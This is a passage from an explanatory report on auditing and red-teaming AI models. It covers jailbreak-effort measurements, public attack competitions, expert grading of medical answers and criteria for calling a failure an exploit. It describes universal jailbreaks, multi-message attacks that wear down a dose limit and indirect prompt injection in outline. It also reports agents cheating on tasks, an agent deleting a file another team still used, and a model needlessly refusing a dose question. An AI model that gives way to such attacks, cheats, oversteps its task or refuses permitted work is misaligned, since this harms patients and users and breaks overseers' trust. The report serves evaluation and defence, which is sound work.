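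In the same study, a panel of three judge models reviewed every apparent success and decided by majority vote. A later version covering a third model, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used five judges and required at least four to agree. A stricter panel tends to count fewer successes, so a difference in results between the two versions doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the models.

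Many common safety benchmarks are also limited because they send one message and score one reply. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), an analysis of 15 models, argues that such benchmarks systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep the conversation going. It recommends a manual review of any model whose results in single-message and multi-message tests differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the hospital's auditor encountered the same limitation when no single message got the assistant to abandon its dose limit.

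Fixed sets are still useful for comparing models. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced one such comparison on December 1. It combines four public tests with the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It also scores replies to harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. The firm tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker would leave the filters out.

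Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions. For now, a buyer can use the score to rule out models that fall for well-known tricks, but would need other evidence of how well a model resists skilled attackers.

### Effort as a measure

If skilled attackers nearly always get in eventually, it makes sense to ask how much effort they needed, which testers measure in expert hours, attempts or money. Testers also have to report what the attack achieved. A first jailbreak may yield one forbidden answer, while a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of malicious requests. The universal kind is much more useful to someone planning a complicated crime, who would need many answers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate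 information.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its best-known comparison involves two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Davies gave further figures for differences between subjects and developers:

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
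| One model, different harmful requests | About 10 minutes for other subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly fortyfold increase in expert effort, which Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of six months earlier. The second row is less encouraging, because companies had put extra defences around biological weapons and the same model was still easy to break on other subjects. A hospital therefore can't assume that defences against biological weapons will stop its assistant from recommending a wrong dose.

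Auditors cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. Using data from a public competition with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the large improvements in robustness mostly to companies' investment in defences, such as separate monitoring models. Much of that investment is wasted if a model's parameters are public, because anyone can switch off the monitors and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

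The fortyfold difference may partly reflect which attacks were already public. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a published attack, while the 7 hours included inventing a new one. Neither figure includes the time spent inventing the published attack. A jailbreak that took hours to develop can take others only minutes to use once its discoverer publishes it.

The testers' growing skill distorts the comparison in the other direction. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, so an hour of its work probably achieved more in 2025 than in 2024. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

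The institute's newest results concern GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, relays them from the safety-testing document OpenAI published with the model. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools to look for vulnerabilities and develop exploits. OpenAI reproduced the attacks reported before release and took measures against them, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

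The "within hours" result and the earlier "over 7 hours" result can't show a trend, or that progress had stopped, because they come from different subjects and one involves answers to questions while the other involves long tasks with tools. They do show that a good team could still find universal jailbreaks in 2026.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less to jailbreak, and the estimates for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

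A dollar estimate is easier to compare with a threat model than a count of expert hours. A teenager is unlikely to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, but a criminal gang might, and a government could easily afford it. The estimate still depends on FAR.AI's methods, and an attacker with a better method could spend less. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points to the wider problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, an auditor who reports how much effort an attack took should also report who did the work, what they already knew and what they counted as success.

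### Gray Swan's tracker and public competitions

Another option is to measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, scores the safeguards of 54 models this way. Two of its 17 benchmarks use jailbreaks of one or several messages to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan draws attacks from its public competitions and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

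These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

By this measure, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates are low for all three models, but an attacker can keep trying, so the chance of eventually succeeding is higher than the rates in the table. Keeping the items private solves only part of the problem with fixed attacks. A developer can't train on prompts it has never seen, but attacks that people devised against older models may still be a poor guide to what they would devise against a new one.

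Other benchmarks on the tracker don't involve an attacker. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and, without anyone tricking it, deleted a large file that another team was still using. A company that cites its Gray Swan results as proof of resistance to attack should therefore say which benchmark it means.

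Gray Swan's competitions provide the adaptive attackers that a fixed benchmark lacks. The company has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking. According to Kahn, clever contestants in the first competition could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes.

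In the competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or about 2.8 for every 100 messages. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. The rest tried for up to 12 days without success, so a team picked at random from the participants could easily have reported that the models were secure.

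Gray Swan counts each user message in these competitions as an attempt, which makes long attacks look weak. The attack on the hospital's assistant took 25 messages and worked in 5 of 20 conversations. Its success rate was 25% per conversation but 1% per message (5 breaks in 500 attempts).

Red-teaming contests have also changed the kind of attack they test. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest in *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Setting up such an attack takes more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot. The prizes totaled $300,000, and the sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, whose models are among those that Gray Swan tests.

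Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team the most advanced models. This makes competitions harder to compare over time, because a falling break rate could come from better defences or from a shortage of good attackers. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to its platform, partly to attract new attackers.

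## Finding limitations in a specialist domain

A skilled jailbreaker can get a model to recommend a drug dose without knowing whether the dose is harmful. The red team needs someone who knows medicine to judge that, just as it needs a lawyer for questions about leases. Wrong answers in these fields are often as fluent as right ones, so testers who don't know the subject may not suspect them.

### What counts as a domain-specific limitation

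A general weakness found in a specialist field is easy to mistake for a domain-specific limitation. A model that invents references, for example, will invent them in medicine, law and gardening. An auditor can check for this by asking a similar question about another subject. If the model fails there too, the weakness is general, even if it does far more harm in medicine than in gardening.

If an honest nurse asks for a dose and gets a wrong one, the failure isn't an exploit, because there is no attacker. Whether it is domain-specific depends on the cause. If the model multiplied incorrectly, it would probably make the same mistake when calculating how much paint to buy. If it applied an adult rule to a newborn, whose kidneys clear many drugs more slowly, the error is specific to medicine, and a tester who knew nothing about newborns would have missed it. The mistyped weight in the hospital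 example falls in between. Accepting an implausible number is a general weakness, but for most measurements it takes a clinician to know which numbers are implausible. The auditor should record the cause as well as the harm, so that the developer knows what to fix and the hospital knows how much to worry.

Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks how much notice her landlord must give, and a chatbot correctly explains the rules for England. A fact-checker using a textbook on English law would pass the answer. It is still a domain-specific limitation, because legal rules differ between jurisdictions and the tenant may act on the wrong ones. If she never mentioned Scotland, the chatbot's mistake was failing to ask where she lives.

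Doctors treat a failure to ask about a patient's history as a fault in itself. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians mark answers for "missing history taking". In one of their examples, a parent reports that a child passed out while playing sport. A chatbot that offers general advice on fainting without asking questions that might reveal a heart problem has failed, even if the advice is accurate.

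### How experts write the tests

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming event that brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals, with at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians came up with realistic cases, including ethically difficult ones, and their technical colleagues knew ways to push a model to its limits. The organisers supplied invented patient notes so that participants could ask complicated questions without having to write a medical history.

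Participants had to write prompts that someone might really use in medical care. The organisers ruled out prompts that told the model, for example, it was a racist doctor. This excluded some attacks that would probably have worked, but it meant an ordinary doctor could run into any failure the participants found.

The organisers had defined harm before the event, using four questions. Could the answer physically, psychologically or financially hurt a patient who followed it? Does it reveal who the patient is? Does it contain factual errors? Does it repeat a stereotype or discriminate? The standard for safety and accuracy was what a clinician would recommend. Privacy depended on context, since a patient's name is acceptable in a summary for hospital staff but not in a message to the patient's colleagues.

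The teams produced 376 prompts. Chang and colleagues ran them on GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 and, later, GPT-4o. They judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentage doesn't describe current models. The GPT-4o run was a benchmark, because nobody adapted the prompts to the new model.

How the models failed is more useful to an auditor today. They did worse when a user assumed they would help than when the user asked whether something was acceptable. The models answered no when asked directly whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's medical information in a public place, but GPT-4 agreed to write a letter breaking the news of a brain cancer diagnosis for the doctor to leave in the lobby of the patient's office. GPT-4 also cited three real papers to support its advice on a patient's pain, but none of them supported what it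 had said, so checking only that the papers existed would have missed the problem. When a user asked about an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman, GPT-4 declined to help, and the reviewers counted that as inappropriate too.

Test writers can also fail to consider the user. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and found that the interviewees' ideas of risk tended to overlook who is asking and in what setting.

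*Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested a model on 80 fictional cases, each worded in three ways, as if from a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. Two surgeons scored the 240 answers without knowing which framing had produced them. The patient framing led to the highest rate of safety-critical errors, mostly because the model underestimated how urgent the problem was. If surgeons had written all the prompts in the language they use with each other, the model would have looked safer than it was for patients.

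### How experts grade, and how far they agree

Grading usually starts with blinding. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the researchers converted all the answers to plain text and shuffled them so that the graders couldn't recognise a model by its formatting. Two physicians from the relevant specialty then graded each answer separately. When they disagreed, they consulted the medical literature and reached a consensus with a third, more senior physician.

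In Chang and colleagues' study, six medical students with access to a medical library checked the expert teams' grades. Two students reviewed each response, and a third broke ties. Chang and colleagues report that the reviewers eventually agreed on every classification, but not how often they disagreed at first. An auditor needs that number because, if the reviewers first disagreed on half the answers, replacing one of them might have changed the conclusions.

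The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree, but it misleads when harm is rare. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports that graders of 110 chatbot answers about surgery and blood vessels agreed 98.2% of the time on clinical risk. That means they disagreed about just two answers. But two graders who passed almost everything would agree most of the time even if they had never read the answers. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

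κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study's kappa was 0.491. The same figures would result if each grader flagged two of the 110 answers as risky and they had only one of these in common. They would agree on 108 answers, or 98.2%, but chance alone would produce about 96.4% agreement, so kappa would be 0.49. In this example, the graders agree on only one of the three answers that either flagged, which is a poor basis for telling a hospital how many answers are dangerous. With so few cases, the estimate is also very uncertain, and the study's 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 1.

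Using more graders can make ratings more reliable. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five people rated 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. The reliability of one person's accuracy ratings was 0.647 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of the five-person average was 0.902. Averaging reduces the effect of individual graders' quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that all five share, such as one they learned in medical school.

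Graders sometimes disagree because they read a definition differently. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* found low agreement about which answers contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements), so it could not determine with confidence whether hallucinations were associated with harm. Before the main grading begins, an auditor can have all the graders grade the same 20 or 30 answers, then rewrite any definition they read differently.

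Another way to deal with disagreement is to remove the disputed items. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed the training and test material for a Chinese medical model. When a model kept failing a question, the question went to an expert panel, and it was removed or rewritten if the experts could not agree. This is sensible for training material, since a model can't learn much from a contested answer. In an audit, it would be better to keep these questions and check whether the model tells the user that experts disagree, because they include some of the cases where a confident answer is most dangerous.

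### What recent medical studies found

Draelos and colleagues call their study red-teaming, but it was closer to an expert-graded benchmark because they asked each chatbot a fixed set of questions once. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used AI attackers that adapted to each model's answers. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote scenarios, and the researchers then altered details such as the wording or the patient's background. Most of the models in these studies are more than a year old, and some are much older.

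| Study | Test | Models | Graders | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | 222 questions of the kind patients type into a search engine | Four chatbots from 2024 | 15 physicians, one per question | 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic, 5% to 13% unsafe |
| Pan and colleagues | Exam questions, patient cases and privacy scenarios | 15 models, from 2024 to mid-2025 | Mostly programs, with physicians checking samples | Attacks overturned 94% of correct exam answers |
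| Feier and colleagues | 690 scenarios by three clinicians | 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | GPT-5, with people reviewing 10% of answers | Average scores between 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1 |

A hospital that read only the last column might conclude that medical AI was nearly perfect or nearly useless. The studies measured different things.

Draelos and colleagues counted an answer as problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified physician would write. That includes answers that are too long or leave out something important, which is why the problematic rate is so much higher than the unsafe rate. Since only one physician graded each question, we don't know how often a second physician would have agreed. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same physician graded all four answers to a question without knowing which chatbot wrote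 them. A grader's strictness therefore applied to all four chatbots.

Pan and colleagues' 94% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from an unusual test. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and gave an attacking program up to five rounds to produce an error. The program could reverse a question to ask which treatment is *not* best, add an irrelevant story about a relative, or replace the right option with "none of the options are correct". Even the most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions. Physicians checked samples of the altered questions and found 96% or 97% valid for two methods, but only 86% for a third, which added more answer options. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable answers to bad questions. The test was also multiple choice, whereas doctors seeing patients aren't given a list of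 options.

The privacy results are easier to apply to a real hospital, because most of the failures needed no attack. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfill without breaking American or European privacy rules. On average, the models fulfilled them 86% of the time. Instructing the models to follow the privacy rules reduced this to 67%.

Feier and colleagues' averages hide the worst cases. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged only 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. The older model did worse on most scenarios, so its higher minimum doesn't make it the safer choice, but a hospital should read the lowest-scoring scenarios before it gives much weight to the average. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells AI for healthcare, so the hospital might also want someone else to repeat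 the test.

### Mental health, shopping and law

In mental health, the danger is often in what an answer leaves out. Draelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a user said they had just lost their job, then asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o replied with sympathy and a list of bridges. The list may well have been accurate, so a reviewer checking only the facts would have found no problem with it. Someone trained in suicide prevention would have seen a possible warning sign and expected the model to respond to it.

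Feier and colleagues found a similar problem when people reviewed the automated judge's scores. Many of the corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions, where the judge had tended to give too much credit to kind answers that left out a necessary safety step. A criterion such as "responds with empathy" would therefore reward some of the most dangerous answers. A better criterion names the step, such as asking whether the person is safe right now.

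Draelos and colleagues report that earlier studies also found chatbots encouraging delusions. Testers would probably need long conversations to find this, since a reply that agrees with a false belief can be harmless on its own but harmful after many others like it.

Even judging a shopping assistant can take specialist knowledge. Park and colleagues point out that whether one has failed can depend on the product's category, condition and price and on the marketplace's policies. An invented specification can lead directly to a purchase. They also mention mushroom-foraging books sold on Amazon, probably written by AI, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which foraging experts consider life-threatening. An auditor who knew publishing but not foraging might have missed the danger.

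Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI has also used outside experts in law. The example of the Scottish tenant suggests a simple test for this field. A lawyer describes a lease dispute, works out the correct answer in five countries, and then changes only the country in the prompt. If the model gives the same answer for two countries where the correct answers differ, at least one of its answers is wrong.

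To test for bias, by contrast, auditors change a detail that usually should not affect the answer. When Chang and colleagues' teams changed only a patient's race, models included pain management in the plan for a White patient who had fallen but left it out for a Black patient. An auditor in finance would need both kinds of test, and it takes an expert to decide which details should affect the answer. A client's age should change the investment advice, since a retiree has less time to recover from a loss, but a client's surname should not.

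### Other languages and places

Most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, and institutions in rich countries create the overwhelming majority of AI datasets, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Translating an English test is the easiest way to cover another language, and it can find some problems. Pan and colleagues had a program rewrite patients' descriptions of their symptoms in Spanish, Chinese, limited English, African American English, slang, or an unusually polite or rude style, leaving the clinicians' notes unchanged. The models changed their recommendations in 24% of cases. The program picked whichever style seemed most likely to change the answer, so the rate for a typical Spanish-speaking patient is probably lower.

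But a translated test may still assume the conditions of the place where it was written, such as an ambulance that comes in ten minutes or a local clinic with a scanner. Local authors can avoid this. *SafeMed-R1*'s developers wrote about 10,000 hostile medical questions in Chinese, based on the kinds of misuse seen in clinical assistants. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used cases written in Kenya for Kenyan primary care.

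In the Kenyan study, all five models had a better than 90% chance of a high rating in each of the 11 areas graded, even though they were trained mostly on text from elsewhere. The local clinicians' chance was below half in several areas, and only 11% for not leaving out critical information. An auditor shouldn't assume either that a model will fail in an unfamiliar setting or that it will succeed. However, written cases favour whoever writes the fullest answer, and they don't test whether the model would notice that a patient is too ill to sit up.

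### Why findings don't carry over

Expert panels are small and rarely a fair sample of the profession. Chang and colleagues held their event at a single academic centre, entirely in English. Three clinicians wrote all of Feier and colleagues' scenarios. The 160 physicians in *SafeMed-R1* were an unusually large panel, but 47% were in the first or second year of residency.

The experts may also come from the wrong specialty. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, lists one study of advice on acid reflux in which the clinicians were not gastroenterologists. They would recognise an obviously dangerous answer but might miss one that had recently gone out of date.

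A good result in one part of a field is weak evidence of good results in other parts. The models Feier and colleagues tested averaged about 0.96 on avoiding medical errors but between 0.79 and 0.83 on the hardest administrative areas, such as medical billing. When Pan and colleagues switched from exam questions to open-ended patient cases, GPT-4o fell considerably in the ranking and MedGemma, a smaller medical model, moved up.

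Chang and colleagues also found 81 prompts, more than a fifth of the total, that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately but at least one newer model did not. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Even so, a hospital that upgrades its model can't assume that everything it tested before still works. Similarly, Feier and colleagues found that models that were better at resisting hostile prompts were not reliably better at treating patients equally.

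Some fixes work on models from different companies. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested what happens when a doctor gives a model misleading reasoning about a case. Diagnoses became significantly less accurate in 14 of 21 model variants. Adding a signal that the doctor was unsure restored the lost accuracy in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A hospital could reasonably try this with another model, but it would still have to test whether it worked.

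### Grading a model that knows more than the graders

Chang and colleagues judged answers by what a clinician would recommend. This standard works as long as clinicians are usually right, but on some tasks they are now right less often than the best AI systems. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

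Suppose one of these physicians graded the system on 100 of the hard cases and marked an answer wrong whenever it differed from their own diagnosis. The system gets 83 right and the physician gets 36, so they can share at most 36 correct diagnoses. The physician would mark at least 47 correct answers as failures, and an audit report based on those grades would describe the product as dangerous.

Park Jung-min of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports an objection that the physicians in the study were generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this difficult. The physicians also scored only 22% without reference materials, so the conditions they work under matter a great deal. An auditor should recruit specialists as graders and let them look things up, but even that may soon not be enough for some cases.

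The most direct alternative is to check answers against what turned out to be true. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who starts to get worse. The medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The AI correctly suggests that the patient's history of lupus has led to inflammation of the heart. Waiting for the final diagnosis would keep a grader who shared the team's opinion from marking the AI's answer as an error.

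Researchers who know the correct diagnosis can also tell good advice from advice that is only persuasive. In the study of clinicians' input, models listed the correct diagnosis more often when given an expert's sound reasoning, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because they repeated what the expert had said. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points in the variants it significantly harmed, but a grader who believed that reasoning would have scored the drop as an improvement.

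Outcomes are also an imperfect guide to whether advice was good. Published cases are ones that somebody eventually solved. A patient may recover despite terrible advice, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a treatment the patient never received. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, partly addressed these problems by having reviewers judge whether the model's advice was safe, then separately checking the follow-up data for actual harm. An auditor who checked only for actual harm would miss dangerous advice that a clinician had sensibly ignored.

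Graders can also run tests that they can judge without knowing the diagnosis. They can change a patient's race and see whether the model recommends a different treatment without a medical reason. They can check whether a cited paper supports the claim. Pan and colleagues inserted impossible values, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and checked whether the model flagged them.

Another model can help find errors for a person to verify. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a judge that caught mistakes the human reviewers had missed, including drugs that didn't belong in an answer about asthma. Confirming that a drug isn't for asthma is much easier than noticing it in a long answer. The person still has to look up the drug, because the judge may also be wrong.

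An auditor can test whether experts can still improve a model's answers by letting them edit those answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but that by April 2025 newer models outscored doctors without any help. The benchmark, HealthBench, scored answers against criteria that physicians had written. Draelos and colleagues object that it penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician had listed that advice for the question, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. Auditors should therefore also check the edited and unedited answers against known outcomes where possible.

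Experts who score below a model on average can still catch some of its worst mistakes. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patients, described in Portuguese, into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, and five of the 11 models did at least as well as the clinicians as a group. But several models confused the highest risk class with the lowest, which none of the clinicians did.

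## When a harmful output counts as an exploit

Specialists can establish that an answer is wrong and dangerous without knowing whether anyone could deliberately exploit the failure. A hospital needs to know both, because training can teach nurses to avoid an accident but won't stop someone who wants the dangerous answer.

### The parts of an exploit

An exploit has four parts: a weakness in the system, a repeatable way to trigger it, someone who gains, and a victim. The hospital's assistant, for example, stops enforcing a dose limit if a user argues for long enough. If an employee used this weakness to get an oversized painkiller order approved and then sold the surplus, the employee would gain and the hospital would be the victim. The trigger, a long argument, worked in only 5 of 20 conversations, but that is repeatable enough for someone who can keep starting new ones.

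The baby's mistyped weight isn't an exploit, because nobody gains from the overdose. It could become one if someone who wanted to hurt a patient deliberately typed the wrong weight and blamed the assistant. Whether a weakness is exploitable therefore depends partly on the threat model, so an auditor who calls something an exploit should say who would use it and why. Sometimes the person who gains is also the victim, as when someone persuades a chatbot to plan them a dangerously strict diet.

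The non-profit Transluce draws a related distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to decide how much warning to give developers about problems it finds. Under this policy, a *security vulnerability* must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must also be able to exploit it for meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and a specific technical fix must be feasible to implement. Transluce classifies most other problems with models' behaviour, including flattery, deception and hate speech, as *behavioural flaws*. It counts only a small minority of weak safeguards as security vulnerabilities, such as those that allow universal jailbreaks.

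The two distinctions overlap but don't match:

| Case | Exploit? | Probable category under Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak gets help with biological weapons | Yes | Security vulnerability |
| Instructions hidden in an email make an AI agent forward private files | Yes | Security vulnerability, if a specific fix exists |
| A chatbot reliably writes hate speech on request | Yes, if someone uses it to harass people | Behavioural flaw |
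| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | No, because nobody gains | Behavioural flaw |

The condition about a fix causes the most trouble. The UK AI Security Institute expected testers to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had already dealt with in GPT-5.6, so it is debatable whether universal jailbreaks have a specific fix. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities anyway. The condition makes sense for deciding when to warn a developer, since an early warning achieves little if the developer can't fix the problem. But it is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker can keep using a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. Auditors should ignore this condition when deciding whether something is an exploit, and report separately whether a fix exists.

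### From a disturbing output to a finding

*How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a checklist from the trade website Bureau of AI, says that "a disturbing output is where assurance work starts." Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to write a program that supposedly steals saved passwords from a web browser. The program is long and neatly organised, with helpful comments, but it could be either the worst discovery of the audit or useless.

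The first two steps, which the hospital's auditor also took, are to reproduce the output and then judge it against a criterion fixed in advance. Bureau of AI recommends recording the test, including the settings and the interface, in enough detail that an outsider could rerun it from the record alone. Here a colleague repeats the attack in 20 new conversations and gets a similar program in 12 of them. Graders agree that all 12 meet the criterion, "code meant to take data from a device without the owner's permission".

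Then someone has to run the programs on an isolated computer to see whether they work. Perhaps nine crash or rely on browser features that no longer exist, and three do copy the passwords. Someone who only read the code could easily miss the difference, because a language model's broken code looks as convincing as its working code. A criminal with a working program would still need to get it onto someone else's computer and avoid being caught, so the auditor should note whether the chatbot also helped with either of those.

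The fourth step is to compare the output with what people can get without the model. The chatbot has added very little harm if a search engine turns up an equally good program in ten minutes, but a lot if its program gets past current antivirus software and the public ones don't. A human uplift study would give the best evidence, but few auditors can run one for every discovery. Having one competent person search for the same thing under the same time limit takes much less work and is better than guessing.

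Finally, the auditor grades the finding's severity and breadth. Severity is how much harm the output could do, taking into account what was already available. Breadth is how well the method works for other requests, users or versions of the system. A finding is narrow if the method produces only this one program, but it can still be severe, because the program could empty thousands of bank accounts.

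The number of these steps an auditor needs depends on the company's claim. If the company says its chatbot refuses to write malicious code, the auditor can refute this after the second step by showing that the chatbot tried to write some, even if the program crashes or anyone could already have downloaded it. If the company says its chatbot gives criminals no meaningful help, the auditor also needs the third and fourth steps.

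### What one failure proves

Red teams prove that a failure exists by producing an example, as many existence proofs in mathematics do. One dangerous dose was therefore enough to refute the hospital company's broad claim, regardless of how the testers chose the input or how many others they tried first. Reproducing the failure mainly rules out a mistake in the record or a fault that has already disappeared.

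Because of the same freedom to choose inputs, a failure found this way doesn't show how often the model fails. It disproves a claim that the model never fails, but not a claim that it rarely does. One tester might try 3,000 prompts before finding one that works, while another succeeds with her first. If they report only the successful prompt, nobody can tell their results apart. Repeating that prompt 20 times doesn't help much. If it works every time, the auditor has learned that this prompt is reliable, but not how often other prompts work or how often users will send anything like it.

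Hackers and judges argued over what counts as an exploit for two days at the DEF CON conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

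The panel most often rejected reports for giving only a single example of a known type of failure. One harmful answer might point to a systematic problem, or it might reflect the prompts the participant happened to choose. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 prize for evidence of a more general failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped accepting single jailbreaks at the end of the day. The change annoyed one security engineer, but he went on to win two of the larger prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

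Someone who collects only failures can make any model look bad. To guard against this, the DEF CON software logged every prompt and answer. In spot checks, the panel found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed without a jailbreak that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, even though its documentation implied that the model was suitable for all common uses. The panel responded by adding a statement that the model wasn't meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to prevent harm among responsible users. The statement removed the contradiction between the documentation and the model's behavior, but it didn't change how the model answers legal questions. An auditor who checks only whether a system matches its documentation could close a finding because the company now claims less for the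 system.

The panel also discovered a mistake of its own. The organisers had connected OLMo to a safety filter more permissively than the panel expected. When the filter flagged a request, it sent the request back to the model with added instructions to refuse, which the model didn't always follow. Many of the reports reflected this arrangement. They described real failures of the system at DEF CON, but retraining the model would have addressed the wrong part of that system.

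### Scoring the request and the response

Some of the panel's hardest decisions concerned answers that were harmful only if the user had bad intentions. This problem is especially common in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same tools as attackers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, handles it.

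Scale's graders score the request before they see the response, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets a general explanation must still write the code and choose a target, while one who gets working code only has to choose a target.

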